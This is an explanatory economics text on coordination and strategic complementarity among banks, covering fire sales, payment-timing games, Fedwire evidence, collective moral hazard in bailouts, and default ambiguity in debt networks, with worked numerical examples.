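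If the bank waits, however, its owners have an 80% chance of keeping 10 and a 20% chance of getting nothing, which averages 8. They prefer that to a guaranteed 2, since the creditors or their insurer would bear most of the loss from a failure. The bank therefore keeps the securities even though selling them would save it.

When weak banks refuse to sell their securities, they can make one another less willing to sell. Each bank that keeps its securities may have to dump them later, which lowers the expected fire-sale price. Buyers then offer less today, so other weak banks have even less reason to sell early.

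For the buyers, holding cash is a strategic substitute. The more cash other buyers keep, the higher the price in a later fire sale and the smaller the reward for waiting. If their cash raised that price from 0.50 to 0.80, keeping 1 in cash would bring only 1.05 on average, and a buyer would lend at a little over 5%. Hoarding by some buyers therefore weakens the incentive for others to hoard. In Diamond and Rajan's model, a greater chance of withdrawals reduces lending today, but buyers' extra cash raises the fire-sale price.

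Persuading some banks to lend during a crisis can make the others more or less willing to lend. In Bebchuk and Goldstein's model, lending becomes safer as more banks lend. In Diamond and Rajan's, a buyer who lends more leaves less cash for the fire sale, which gives the other buyers more reason not to lend. The amount of idle cash in the system doesn't show which model applies.

Adding cash can also have little effect at first. In one of Diamond and Rajan's numerical examples, prices and lending barely change until buyers have enough cash to keep the weak banks solvent in a fire sale, and then both jump.

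### Waiting to be paid

Banks owe each other payments every working day, and each can save cash by waiting for incoming money before it pays. Many central banks run real-time gross settlement systems, in which each payment transfers central bank money immediately and irrevocably. A bank that has to pay before it has received enough must draw on its own balance or borrow from the central bank.

*The intraday liquidity management game* (Bech and Garratt, 2003) analyses this as a game, and *Intraday Liquidity Management* (Bech, 2008) gives a simple version. Two banks owe each other the same sum today, and each can pay in the morning or the afternoon. Suppose a delay costs a bank 2 in annoyed customers and obtaining the cash costs 5. In the table, each pair of numbers gives a bank's costs of paying early and late, respectively.

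| Central bank credit | If the other pays early | If the other pays late | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 0 or 2 | 0 or 2 | Both pay early |
| For a fee | 0 or 2 | 5 or 2 | Stag hunt |
| Against collateral | 5 or 2 | 10 or 7 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| None | 5 or 2 | 5 or 7 | One pays early, the other late |

The central bank charges a fee on accounts that are overdrawn at noon or at the end of the day. If both banks pay in the morning, the payments cancel out and neither owes anything. If only one bank pays early, it owes the fee, so early payments are strategic complements. Paying late is the risk-dominant choice here because the fee is more than twice the cost of delay.

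Under the collateral rule, a bank has to pledge securities before it can pay, even if the other bank's payment is on its way. Paying early costs a bank 3 more than paying late, whatever the other bank does. The other bank's timing changes the total cost but not this difference, so there is no complementarity. Both banks pay late at a cost of 7 each, although the cost would be 5 each if both paid early.

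If the central bank gives no credit, a bank has to hold a costly balance of its own to pay first. Early payments are then strategic substitutes, because each bank would rather wait if the other is going to pay early, and pay early if the other is going to wait.

These results hold only if cash costs more than delay. Otherwise, both banks pay early under every rule. Bech points out that the cost of delay is hard to observe. The Federal Reserve has charged for overdrafts since 1994, so the stag hunt is the natural model for the United States, but the charges have been very small. Afonso and Shin (2008) calculate in *Precautionary Demand and Liquidity in Payment Systems* that a bank overdrawn by about $3 million throughout the day would have owed $6.58. Banks would face a stag hunt at that price only if delay cost them even less.

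Some payment systems match offsetting payments, so two banks that both pay in the morning need no collateral. In the example, this cuts a bank's cost of paying early from 5 to 0 when the other bank also pays early, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into a game with two equilibria. Complementarity is useful here because it makes early payment by both banks an equilibrium. In Jurgilas and Martin's model of a collateral-based system, such a mechanism encourages earlier payment and always raises welfare.

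Swiss data provide some evidence that banks make payments earlier when the central bank lends to them during the day. The Swiss central bank gave no such credit until 1999. After it began to, the share of payments settled by noon rose from a third to a half, according to a study that Bech cites. But the central bank made the change partly because urgent payments were becoming more common, which would also have brought payments forward.

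### What the Fedwire data show

Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large payments, handled over $3.3 trillion a day in 2020. Before 2008, banks kept small balances at the central bank, called reserves, and relied on incoming payments to fund outgoing ones. Central banks then created so many reserves that most observers thought this reliance had ended. Afonso, Duffie and colleagues tested that belief in *How abundant are reserves?* (2022).

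Researchers followed the 15 accounts that sent the most money, together about $2 trillion a day, minute by minute through the first 100 business days of 2020. They compared what each bank paid in a given minute with what it had received over the previous 15 minutes, controlling for lasting differences between banks, for busy and quiet days, and for some parts of the day. Receipts that were 1% higher predicted payments that were 0.4% higher in the next minute.

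| Version of the estimate | Rise in payments predicted by 1% more receipts |
|---|---|
| Main estimate, 2020 | 0.40% |
| Allowing for the bank's payments in the previous minute | 0.26% |
| Allowing for its payments earlier that day | 0.19% |
| Receipts over 30 minutes instead of 15 | 0.57% |
| Main method, 2010–2020 | 0.24% |
| Ordinary regression, 2020 | 0.04%, indistinguishable from zero |

The main estimate differs from the ordinary regression's because banks sent no payments in about 45% of the minutes, which an ordinary regression handles badly. The main method, a Tobit model, treats such a minute as one in which the bank's inclination to pay fell below a cut-off.

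The response was stronger when reserves were lower. Afonso and colleagues found this pattern across days in 2020, though with only marginal statistical significance, and quarterly estimates since 2010 also tend to rise as reserves fall. Banks received more of their money late in the afternoon on days with low reserves. Other factors must matter too, because the 2020 estimate is higher than the ten-year figure even though reserves in 2020 were large for the decade.

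These findings are good evidence that payments follow receipts, but they do not establish how much one bank's payments cause another's. A shared burst of business can raise a bank's receipts and then its payments without any response to other banks. Afonso and colleagues control for each half-hour of the afternoon separately but treat 6 am to 2 pm as one block, so a busy spell at ten in the morning could look like banks responding to one another. Customers can produce the same pattern when they receive money and immediately send it on. The estimate also halves when the model includes what the bank had already paid that day, which suggests that some of the original link reflected how busy the bank was.

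The link with reserves is the best argument that banks choose some of the response. A bank with ample reserves has less need to wait for receipts, whereas its customers have no obvious reason to pass money on more slowly when it holds more reserves. However, days with low reserves may differ in other ways, for example because of tax payments.

The 0.4% estimate also cannot be used as the slope of a best response in the multiplier formula. The model uses the logarithm of one plus the dollars paid so that it can include minutes with no payments. But a change from no payment to some payment has no percentage size, and the estimate would be different if payments were measured in millions of dollars. The direction of the effect is therefore more reliable than its exact size.

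### September 2001 and September 2019

Before 2008, banks' reserves and cash came to only about 1% of what they paid out in a day. Afonso and Shin point out that each dollar therefore had to change hands about a hundred times. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, banks became more cautious and tried to build up their balances. Each bank that held back payments deprived others of receipts they needed, so those banks held back as well, and payment volumes spiraled downward.

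The attacks were also a common shock, which makes the banks' responses to each other hard to measure. Afonso and Shin explored those responses in a model of 50 banks based on Fedwire. They started with trouble at a single bank, such as a rumour that made others stop paying it, and let the remaining banks become more cautious when their own cash ran short. Those changes in behaviour had a larger effect than the initial trouble. The result supports the account of a spiral, but the size of the effect depends on the rules they gave the banks.

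In September 2019, interest rates on overnight repos backed by US Treasury securities jumped by more than ten percentage points. Repos are short-term loans secured on assets such as government bonds. Reserves totalled at least $1 trillion, far more than before 2008, but banks held part of them back to comply with regulations and their own emergency plans. Copeland, Duffie and Yang, cited by Afonso and colleagues, found that such jumps were much more likely when the largest repo lenders received payments late. A bank still waiting for payments in the afternoon is reluctant to lend the reserves it has. This links payment delays to hoarding, although a general shortage of reserves could cause both the delays and the high rates.

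Banks may also delay payments because past delays lead them to expect more. In *Payments, Reserves, and Financial Fragility* (Goldstein, Yang and Zeng, 2024), a bank that pays gives up reserves it could use for other purposes, and it gains only if others pay it back later. Banks always pay when reserves are plentiful, but when reserves are scarcer, a bank may stop paying because others recently stopped, even if it has enough cash. Faster payment technology does not necessarily remove this danger.

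There are two possible explanations for why banks on Fedwire pay more after receiving money. They may have needed the cash, or the incoming payments may have reassured them that other banks were still paying. Both explanations imply a stronger response when reserves are low, so the estimates cannot distinguish between them. A central bank could end the cash shortage at once by lending to every bank, but a bank that doubted the others might still wait to see them pay.

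## Why banks take the same risks beforehand

Banks that expect help from the central bank in a crisis have less reason to prepare for one. Before 2007, many banks funded long-term assets with debt they had to renew every few weeks. Farhi and Tirole (2012), in *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts*, point to the vehicles behind the asset-backed commercial paper market, which collapsed in 2007. These vehicles borrowed for less than a month on average, and the banks promised to support them if lenders withdrew. In January 2007 such borrowing came to 77% of Citibank's equity and 201% of ABN Amro's.

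When one bank relies on short-term debt because it expects help in a crisis, that is ordinary moral hazard. Farhi and Tirole explain why many banks might do so at once, which they call collective moral hazard. The authority's response to a crisis depends on how many banks are in trouble, so each bank's gain from short-term debt can rise with the number of others that rely on it.

### Why the authority saves many banks but not a few

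In their model, short-term debt lets a bank grow but leaves it without cash in a crisis. Suppose a bank has 10 of its own money and the chance of a crisis is 25%. Each unit it invests yields 0.2 in safe cash halfway through. In a crisis, the bank must put in another 1 per unit to keep the investment going, and lenders will advance only 0.8 of that because they can't claim the whole return.

If the bank saves the cash it receives halfway through for a crisis, it can invest 40 at the start. If it promises that cash to short-term lenders, it can borrow more and invest 50. But it then has nothing to add to the lenders' 0.8 in a crisis and must abandon the whole investment.

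The authority can save the bank by making borrowing cheaper. If lenders accept a return 20% below normal, the bank can raise 1 by promising to repay 0.8. Farhi and Tirole's term "interest-rate policy" also covers government guarantees on debt and central bank loans against poor collateral.

Cutting interest rates has several drawbacks. Savers earn less, and their loss grows with the amount that troubled banks borrow. Healthy firms also borrow more, some of them for projects that aren't worth doing. Banks conclude that the authority is willing to rescue them, so they keep less cash in future. The last two drawbacks are much the same however many banks the authority is saving, so it cuts rates only if enough banks are in trouble.

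### A hundred banks

In a simpler example, each of 100 banks can be prudent and earn 5, or take a risk and earn 8 unless a shock hits. The shock has a probability of 0.25 and hits every bank that took the risk at the same time. Each of those banks then loses 20 unless the authority rescues it, in which case it still earns 8.

Suppose saving one exposed bank is worth 2 to the authority, net of the subsidy, and low interest rates do 60 of damage elsewhere. The authority then lowers rates only if more than 30 banks are exposed. Without a rescue, a bank's expected gain from taking the risk is 0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 20 = 1.

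| Other banks exposed | Prudence | Risk | Gain from risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 or fewer | 5 | 1 | −4 |
| 30 or more | 5 | 8 | 3 |

It is an equilibrium for all the banks to be prudent, because none of them wants to be the only one exposed. It is also an equilibrium for all of them to be exposed, because a bank that turned prudent would give up 3. A mix of prudent and exposed banks is not an equilibrium, because one group or the other would rather switch. Farhi and Tirole's full model also has intermediate equilibria, in which the authority cuts rates a little and banks hold somewhat less cash.

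A bank should take the risk if it thinks the chance of a rescue is above 4/7, or about 57%. A bank that has no idea how many of the other 99 banks will take it, and treats every number from 0 to 99 as equally likely, puts that chance at 70%.

A reckless minority can be enough to lead the other banks to take the same risk. Suppose 30 banks have misjudged the risk, or found a way around regulation, and are exposed whatever the others do. Any bank that joins them brings the number to 31, which is enough for a rescue, so the prudent equilibrium disappears.

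The banks earn 8 in the risky equilibrium instead of 5, so it is not a coordination failure among them. Savers and taxpayers bear the cost. In Farhi and Tirole's model, bankers prefer equilibria with lower interest rates, while overall welfare is highest when there is no rescue. Trust between these banks would help them reach the outcome that is worst for everyone else, unlike trust between creditors, which can prevent a run.

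If the authority could bind itself never to rescue anyone, risk would always be worth 1 and every bank would be prudent. But once a shock has hit 100 exposed banks, saving them is worth 200 to the authority and causes only 60 in damage. Banks can work this out in advance, so a promise to refuse doesn't deter them. The authority in Ennis and Keister's model faced the same difficulty when it softened a suspension of withdrawals after a run had begun.

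The number of exposed banks matters because low interest rates can't be targeted at individual banks. If the authority could identify each bank in trouble and help it without harming the rest of the economy, it would gain 2 from even a single rescue. Every bank would then take the risk whatever the others did. Their choices would no longer be strategic complements, though the moral hazard would be worse.

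In practice, an authority may mistake a healthy bank for a distressed one and waste money on it. Farhi and Tirole therefore let the authority combine low rates with direct payments. Low rates remain part of the best rescue because they mainly help banks that need to borrow. The authority adds direct payments only when a large share of banks is in trouble.

### Choosing when to fail

Suppose the shock hits each exposed bank independently, still with a probability of 0.25. Even if all 100 banks are exposed, usually only about 25 are in trouble at once. When one bank is in trouble, the chance that at least 30 others are too is about 14%, so risk is worth only about 2, and banks prefer prudence.

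Taking risk is profitable in this example only if banks fail together, so each bank has a reason to choose the same risk as the others. If most of them lend against property, a bank that lends to oil producers instead would fail alone in an oil slump and get no help. In Farhi and Tirole's model, banks concentrate their failures in the same circumstances, but nothing determines whether the risk they share will be property, foreign bonds or something else.

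Standard portfolio theory predicts that a bank should avoid other banks' risks, because investors pay more for a project that does well when the market does badly. Expected rescues can also reverse how banks usually respond to danger. If a crisis is likely to hit a larger share of banks, a rescue becomes more likely, so banks may hold less cash instead of more.

Banks also have a reason to take different risks. In *Too Many to Fail*, a 2007 article by Acharya and Yorulmazer that Farhi and Tirole discuss, a bank that survives its rival's failure can buy the rival at a profit, but if both fail, the authority rescues both.

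Suppose each of two banks fails with probability 0.25, a rescue is worth 10 to a failed bank, and buying a failed rival is worth 6 to the surviving bank. If they take the same risk and fail together, each expects 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 from rescues. If they take different risks and never fail together, each expects 0.25 × 6 = 1.5 from purchases. They therefore choose the same risk, but they would choose different ones if a purchase were worth 12.

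Farhi and Tirole leave out this incentive by assuming that only a bank's own managers can run its projects, so other banks have no advantage in buying that bank. They add that expected rescues weaken the incentive anyway, because nobody gains by saving cash for bargains that the authority will prevent.

Connected banks may take excessive risks even without a rescue of this kind. *Endogenous Risk Exposure and Systemic Instability* finds that the connections between banks make their risk choices strategic complements, and that excessive risk-taking is worst in dense networks.

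### The reflection problem

To test these theories, researchers need evidence that banks respond to one another. A bank may take more liquidity risk when its rivals do because they are all reacting to the same news, as can happen with asset sales. The rivals may also be responding to the bank, so researchers can't tell from the correlation who influenced whom. The economist Charles Manski called this the reflection problem in 1993.

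Suppose two banks each adjust their short-term debt for their own reasons and also match half of any change by the other, so the true response is 0.5. If those reasons are independent and move debt by similar amounts, an ordinary regression of one bank's debt on the other's gives 0.8, because it counts influence in both directions.

Researchers can avoid the problem with an instrument, something that changes the rivals' choices and can affect the bank only through those choices. *Strategic Liquidity Mismatch and Financial Sector Stability* (Silva, 2019) uses the rivals' foreign owners. Suppose a Spanish bank competes with the Spanish subsidiary of a French group. The French parent manages liquidity for the whole group, so when it takes more risk, its subsidiary tends to do so too. If the Spanish bank then follows, it is probably responding to the subsidiary, because it has no direct tie to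 the parent, its "peer's peer".

Silva applied this method to 1,584 commercial banks in OECD countries from 1999 to 2014, comparing each with banks of similar size in the same country. The main measure of liquidity risk adds half the value of a bank's illiquid assets and liquid debts, subtracts half the value of its liquid assets, long-term debt and equity, and divides by total assets. The bank in Whelan's balance sheet would score 0.77.

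When rivals' scores rose by one standard deviation, a bank's own score rose by up to 28%. The effect came mainly from lending and from banks that were already riskier. Silva also found that banks imitated their rivals only when the rivals were taking more risk.

*Strategic complementarity in banks' funding liquidity choices and financial stability* (Silva, 2016), an earlier version of the research, estimates that a bank's score rises by between 0.39 and 0.77 points for each one-point rise in its rivals' average score. Under the simple multiplier formula, banks' responses to one another would magnify a common shock by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3. This range is too wide for forecasting, and if banks copy only increases in risk, the multiplier applies only to shocks that raise risk.

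The instrument fails if something affects both the French parent and the Spanish bank directly. Silva's controls remove changes that affect every country in the same year, but they would not fully remove a change confined to France and Spain, such as a fall in funding costs.

A one-standard-deviation increase in the strength of imitation among banks was also associated with up to 7% more default risk at individual banks and up to 13% more systemic risk. This evidence is weaker, because Silva measures imitation by country and year, and countries where banks imitated one another more may have differed in other ways.

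Results can also depend on how researchers handle the reflection problem. Bonfim and Kim (2012), in a draft titled *Liquidity risk in banking*, studied European and North American banks from 2002 to 2009. Their ordinary regressions showed banks following domestic rivals on two of three liquidity measures. When they used the liquidity predicted from rivals' observable characteristics as an instrument, the effect disappeared except among the largest banks. That instrument has a weakness, since a bank may respond directly to a rival's size or other characteristics.

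Yet the published version, *Liquidity Risk and Collective Moral Hazard* (Bonfim and Kim, 2019), reports strong and robust peer effects before the crisis. Together with Silva's results, this makes it likely that banks influenced one another's liquidity choices, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

### Rescue, learning or pay

Banks may copy each other even if they don't expect a rescue. A bank that is unsure how much cash to hold may follow rivals that seem better informed. Managers may also copy rivals because shareholders compare them with those rivals, and because failing along with everyone else harms their reputation less than failing alone. In the summer of 2007 Charles Prince, then head of Citigroup, said that while the music was playing "you have to get up and dance". Farhi and Tirole quote this remark, but a manager worried about falling behind could have said it without expecting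 a rescue.

Silva's 2016 version found that banks did not respond to banks of similar size in other countries. The rescue theory predicts this, since banks in different countries usually depend on different authorities. But the result could also arise because managers know more about domestic rivals and shareholders are more likely to compare them with those rivals. Bonfim and Kim's draft, however, found some imitation across borders on one of its measures.

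If learning were the main motive, small banks should copy large ones, which have more expertise. Silva found instead that banks followed others of their own size. But in another draft, Silva reported that small banks responded to both small and large banks, so the finding is only modest evidence against learning.

Learning also has trouble explaining why banks copy their rivals' risks but not their caution, because a bank could learn either from its rivals. The rescue theory doesn't explain this well either, because it predicts that banks will copy caution too. In the example with 100 banks, if the number exposed falls from 60 to 20, a rescue is no longer likely and the remaining 20 should become prudent. Shared incentives fit the finding best, because managers who fear reporting lower profits than their rivals have more reason to copy risk than caution.

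Studies of government guarantees come closer to testing the rescue motive, but their results differ. Silva cites Gropp and colleagues (2011), who studied banks in 30 OECD countries in 2003 and found that guarantees for a bank's competitors reduced its own capital and liquidity. Mariathasan and colleagues (2014), covering 90 countries from 2001 to 2013, found that banks held less capital when their competitors could expect support, but no less liquidity. Guarantees can also put pressure on unprotected banks by letting their protected rivals borrow more cheaply. A better test would follow the same banks through a believable change in rescue policy. Banks that had been counting on a rescue should imitate one another less once it became unlikely, even if they could still learn from rivals and their managers' pay had not changed.

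More recent research has found that banks also imitate each other in ways that reduce risk. Duarte (2025), in *Bank Liquidity Management and Payout Policy under Peer Pressure*, uses American data from 1987 to 2020. A one-standard-deviation increase in peer pressure was associated with 2% to 12% more cash reserves and a 1% to 17% lower dividend payout ratio. Duarte concludes that peer pressure made banks safer, which is hard to reconcile with Silva's finding that banks copy only risk.

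The direction of the response may also change over time. Kuo's *The Peer Effect in Bank Risk-Taking in Taiwan* uses share prices to estimate how closely 21 listed banks were connected from 2009 to 2024. Over the whole period, banks tended to take more risk when their peers did, but after the COVID-19 pandemic they tended to take less risk when their peers took more. Kuo attributes this change to greater uncertainty about the economy. Share prices also move together when banks already hold similar assets, so some of the apparent imitation may come from shared exposures. But if the reversal is real, Taiwanese banks' risk choices changed from strategic complements to substitutes within a few years, and estimates from before the pandemic would have had the wrong sign afterwards.

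## Mutual debts and indeterminate defaults

Debts between banks can allow several outcomes even if nobody chooses anything. This differs from the runs and freezes described so far, where several outcomes were possible because people based their choices on what they expected others to do. Suppose two banks each owe the other 1 and own nothing else, and a bank that defaults pays its creditors nothing. Two outcomes are then consistent with the same contracts and assets. If bank A pays, bank B has the money to pay A, and both clear their debts. If A defaults, B receives nothing and defaults too, which leaves A with nothing to pay.

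Joseph Stiglitz, the World Bank's chief economist during the East Asian crisis of the late 1990s, recalled that nobody could tell which firms were bankrupt. Each firm's solvency depended on whether its debtors would pay, and that depended on their own debtors. Sorting this out took years. *Default Ambiguity* (Schuldenzucker, Seuken and Battiston, 2020) quotes Stiglitz and shows that an authority can be unable to tell which firms are bankrupt even if it knows every contract.

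### Clearing vectors

To work out who can pay whom, economists look for a clearing vector, which lists the total each bank pays under three bankruptcy rules. A bank pays its debts in full if it can; otherwise, it pays out everything it has, and its creditors share that in proportion to their claims. Each bank's money includes what other banks pay it, so the entries depend on one another. Eisenberg and Noe (2001), in *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems*, proved that a clearing vector always exists and is unique under mild conditions.

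The two banks in the example have nothing except their claims on each other. If a default destroys no value, any equal payments between 0 and 1 obey the rules. Both banks could pay 0.3, for instance, since each would be paying out all it received. But suppose A also has 0.1 in cash. If neither bank could pay in full, B would pay A exactly what it received from A, while A would pay B 0.1 more than it received from B. These can't both be true, so both banks must pay in full, which they can do by passing the 0.1 back and forth ten times.

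Economists call the solution generically unique because multiple solutions exist only in special cases, such as a closed loop of banks with no outside money. A later paper with the same main title, *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems* (2022), removes these exceptions by assuming that nobody pays anything when nobody has outside money.

Real defaults destroy value through legal fees, fire sales and lost business. Rogers and Veraart (2013) and *Financial Networks and Contagion* (Elliott, Golub and Jackson, 2014) allow for these losses, which make several clearing vectors possible again.

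Suppose each of two banks owes the other 100 and has 20 of other assets, and a defaulting bank loses 30% of everything it has. If both pay, each keeps its 20. If both default, each receives 46.7 from the other and has 66.7 in total. It loses 20 of this to default costs, an amount equal to its other assets, and pays out the remaining 46.7.

Both outcomes are possible if each bank's other assets are worth less than its debt times the share lost in default. That limit is 30 here, and would be 10 if the share lost were only 10%. The formula comes from Jackson and Pernoud (2020), *Credit Freezes, Equilibrium Multiplicity, and Optimal Bailouts in Financial Networks*, and holds for a ring of any number of identical banks in which each owes the next. Jackson and Pernoud cite estimates that default destroys around 20% to 30% of a bank's assets, and possibly more in a crisis.

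### Why it takes a cycle

Jackson and Pernoud prove that there can be several solutions only if the network contains a cycle of debts, in which one bank owes a second, the second owes a third, and so on back to the first. Without a cycle, some banks have no claims on other banks, so their own assets determine what they can pay. This determines what banks with claims only on that group can pay, and so on through the network. Conversely, any network with a cycle has several solutions for some default costs and asset values.

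As in a game of strategic complements, there is a best equilibrium, with the fewest defaults, and a worst one, with the most. Every bank is worth at least as much in the best equilibrium as in the worst.

One of their examples has two cycles that share a bank. Bank 1 has outside assets worth 1 and owes 1 to bank 2. Bank 2 owes 1 each to banks 1 and 3, and bank 3 owes 1 to bank 2. Banks 2 and 3 have no outside assets, and a bank that defaults loses half of its total assets. In the best equilibrium everyone pays. In the worst, bank 1 still pays, but bank 2 owes 2 and receives only 1 from bank 1 and 1/7 from bank 3. It defaults and pays 2/7 to each creditor, so bank 3 defaults as well.

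If bank 2 had 1 unit of its own, bank 1's payment would let it pay in full, and bank 3 could then pay too. A single sound bank can therefore clear several cycles, but only if the banks where the cycles meet have some spare capital.

Fire sales can create a cycle of dependence between banks even when their debts do not form one. Suppose bank 2 is insolvent and owes money to bank 1, which owes money only to outsiders. If bank 1 survives, bank 2's assets sell for nearly their full value, and the proceeds keep bank 1 solvent. If bank 1 fails too, prices collapse and bank 2 pays it nothing, so either outcome is possible.

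### What banks can pay and what they choose to pay

"Equilibrium" has a narrower meaning here than in a bank run. Jackson and Pernoud (2020), in *Systemic Risk in Financial Networks*, explain that it refers only to "coherent accounting". A patient depositor in Diamond's bank could wait, but joins a run because withdrawing pays better. A bank in a debt cycle, by contrast, pays whenever it can. It defaults because it hasn't received the money it needs, and confidence that the money will arrive doesn't let it pay. The banks' payments depend on one another through their contracts, but no bank chooses its payment as a best response to the others.

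Jackson and Pernoud still describe the avoidable defaults as essentially coordination failures, since the banks could have cancelled some of the debts. They also note that the model can be written as a game in which banks choose how much to repay and prefer to pay when they can. Repayments would then be strategic complements, because each bank can pay more when the others do.

The two kinds of indeterminacy overlap when banks that could pay choose not to, as they may on Fedwire if they doubt that others will pay. If two banks owe each other 1 and each has 1 in cash, the clearing rules allow only one solution, in which both pay. But if each bank doubts that the other will pay, a second outcome is possible, in which both hold back their cash.

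Expectations also affect whether anyone will lend. A bank in a stalled cycle can usually take out a short-term loan, make the first payment, and repay the loan when the money comes back around the cycle. Jackson and Pernoud (2024) point out that such loans became scarce when lenders lost confidence in 2008. This made possible a freeze that short-term credit would have prevented.

Most earlier studies of these networks assumed the equilibrium with the fewest defaults. That looks optimistic, because Csóka and Herings (2018), whom Jackson and Pernoud cite, showed that most decentralised ways of settling debts lead to the worst equilibrium. The first example shows why. If each bank pays only out of money it already has, neither can make the first payment. Eisenberg and Noe's model settles all debts at once, but *Sequential Defaulting in Financial Networks* (2020) points out that events in a real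 financial system mostly happen one after another.

### What a rescue costs

An authority can start a stalled cycle with a loan. If it lends 1 to bank A in the first example, A pays B, B pays A, and A repays the authority. But if a bank owes 10, has only 6, and has no claims on anyone, the authority has to add 4 and won't get the money back.

Jackson and Pernoud show that the money needed to rescue a whole network divides into two parts. Some banks could not pay their debts even if everyone paid them in full, and the money that fills those gaps is lost. Any further money only breaks self-fulfilling cycles, and the authority can recover all of it. In practice recovery may be harder, and the authority still has to find the money first. A rescued bank may also spend the money on something other than its debts, as happened in 2008, when some of the rescue money went on bonuses. This risk is one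 reason for an authority to pay a bank's debts directly.

The cheapest way to rescue a bank is often indirect, by rescuing its debtors. Suppose one bank, the hub, owes 1 to each of three smaller banks, and each of them owes 2 to the hub. The smaller banks have 1.5 each in other assets and the hub has none. No bank can pay anything until it can pay in full, so all four default in the worst equilibrium. Rescuing the hub directly would cost 3. But a smaller bank needs only 0.5 to pay the hub 2, so rescuing two of them costs 1 and brings the hub 4, more than the 3 it owes. The hub can then pay the third small bank, which can pay its own debt. The indirect rescue is cheaper because it uses the smaller banks' own assets. Some economists see the American government's rescue of the insurer AIG in 2008 as an indirect rescue of Goldman Sachs and other creditors.

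In large networks with many overlapping cycles, finding the cheapest rescue is NP-hard. This means it is at least as hard as every problem for which a computer can check a proposed answer quickly, in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. No known method solves all cases of an NP-hard problem that quickly. A well-known example is choosing which items to pack in a knapsack, given their values, their weights and a weight limit. In a rescue, a bank's cost is like an item's weight, and the payments it would release are like the item's value. But saving one bank also changes the cost of saving the next, so the order matters. Fifteen banks can be rescued in more than a trillion orders, and twenty in more than a billion billion.

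This describes the hardest cases. If no bank belongs to more than one cycle, the authority can go through the cycles in order and rescue the cheapest bank in each one that is still stalled. For other networks, Jackson and Pernoud propose ranking banks by the benefit of a rescue per unit of cost. This rule doesn't always find the cheapest rescue, but it never costs the authority more than half the banks' total shortfall. In the example with the hub, that limit is 2.25.

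### Cancelling debts in a circle

Netting removes cycles of debt. Suppose A owes B 10, B owes C 8, and C owes A 6. Cancelling 6 from each debt leaves A owing B 4 and B owing C 2, which removes the cycle without changing any bank's net position. If banks cancel every cycle, the best and worst equilibria coincide, and a rescue has to cover only unrecoverable losses.

Fleming and Keane (2021), whom Jackson and Pernoud cite, found that almost 74% of settlement failures in the US Treasury market in March 2020 were "daisy-chain" failures, which central netting of all trades would have avoided. But a chain doesn't have to form a cycle, so we can't infer from this figure how many of the failures were self-fulfilling.

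Companies that offer netting, often called portfolio compression, mostly handle derivatives. Even there, D'Errico and Roukny (2019) estimated that European institutions could have cancelled up to three-quarters of the face value of one type, credit default swaps. Cancelling a long cycle of debts requires many banks to show their accounts to the same organisation, and the debts may fall due on different dates. Banks may also want to keep their existing trading partners, or hold offsetting debts as insurance against a shortage of cash. Jackson and Pernoud note that netting can worsen a cascade of defaults when default costs are low and banks differ enough from one another.

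### A range instead of a probability

As long as cycles of debt remain, a bank's assets and contracts may not determine a single probability of default. Roukny, Battiston and Stiglitz (2018), in *Interconnectedness as a source of uncertainty in systemic risk*, calculate the probability that all banks default, once assuming the best equilibrium whenever there are several and once assuming the worst. The difference between these two probabilities measures the uncertainty that would remain even if a regulator knew every contract and the odds of every shock.

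Suppose each of two banks has equity of 10, outside assets of 100 and a claim of 10 on the other. The outside assets may gain or lose up to 20%, with every result in that range equally likely. A bank fails on its own if it loses more than 10% of its outside assets. If it loses its claim on the other bank, its equity is gone and any loss on its outside assets makes it fail. When both banks lose between 0 and 10% of their outside assets, they may both survive or both fail.

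| | Both fail, best equilibrium | Both fail, worst equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Separate shocks, nothing recovered | 18.75% | 25% |
| Separate shocks, half the claim recovered | 12.5% | 14.1% |
| Same shock, nothing recovered | 25% | 50% |

For two identical banks with separate shocks, the gap is (β(1 − *R*)/2εσ)². β is the bank's claims on other banks divided by its equity, and *R* is the share of those claims it recovers after a default. ε is its outside assets divided by its equity, and σ is the largest possible gain or loss on those assets. Recovering half of the claims rather than nothing therefore cuts the gap by three-quarters.

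When identical banks take the same risk, the gap grows from about 6 percentage points to 25, because both banks are in the doubtful range at the same time. If the banks differ, a shared shock can reduce the uncertainty, since when a loss puts one bank in that range, the other may clearly default or clearly survive.

The gap is also smaller in a longer ring. With four such banks and separate shocks, it would be only 0.4 points, because one bank that is clearly strong or clearly weak determines the outcome for the whole ring. Roukny and colleagues find more uncertainty in a network with a hub, which contains more cycles.

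### When no outcome is best for everyone

With ordinary debts, one solution is best for every bank, so an authority that has to choose between several has an obvious candidate. Credit default swaps can eliminate that candidate, because they can make one bank's default help another. The writer of a swap agrees to pay the holder if a third party defaults, and pays more when the third party repays less of its debt.

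Schuldenzucker and colleagues give an example in which banks A and B each owe 1 to outsiders and own only a swap on the other, which pays 2 if the other repays nothing. If B defaults, A receives 2, pays its debt and keeps 1. Since A has not defaulted, B's swap pays nothing and B defaults. It is equally consistent for A to default and B to survive. If a defaulting bank loses half of what it receives, there is no other solution, so the authority has to choose which bank to save. Banks would have good reason to lobby over that choice. In practice, a committee that includes the most active dealers decides whether a swap has to pay, so if A were a member, it might save itself by persuading the others that B has defaulted.

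Sometimes there is no solution. Suppose A owes 1 to an outsider and has only a claim of 2 on B, while B has only a swap on A that pays up to 6. If A pays in full, the swap pays nothing, so B can't pay A and A can't pay its creditor. If A defaults and again loses half of what it receives, it repays at most half of its debt. The swap then pays at least 3, so B pays A its 2 and A has enough to pay in full. Without default costs, A could pay 6/7 of its debt and all the payments would be consistent.

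Both problems disappear if banks may hold swaps only to insure loans they have made. Sending every contract through a central counterparty, which stands between the two sides of each trade, does not guarantee a solution.

Finding the best solution is also computationally hard. Papp and Wattenhofer (2020), in another paper called *Default Ambiguity*, considered many goals an authority might have and found that even getting reasonably close to the best solution is NP-hard for all of them. Restricting either the network's structure or the banks' funds did not help, but restricting both left a single solution that is easy to find.

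An authority cannot always tell what share of its debts a bank will repay by examining only nearby contracts. For any chosen number of links, *Approximate clearing in financial networks with credit default swaps* (2026) constructs two networks that look identical within that distance of certain banks, but in which those banks repay different shares of their debts. A method that examines only contracts within that distance must give the same answer for both networks, so it will be wrong about at least one.

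## Are real runs coordination failures?

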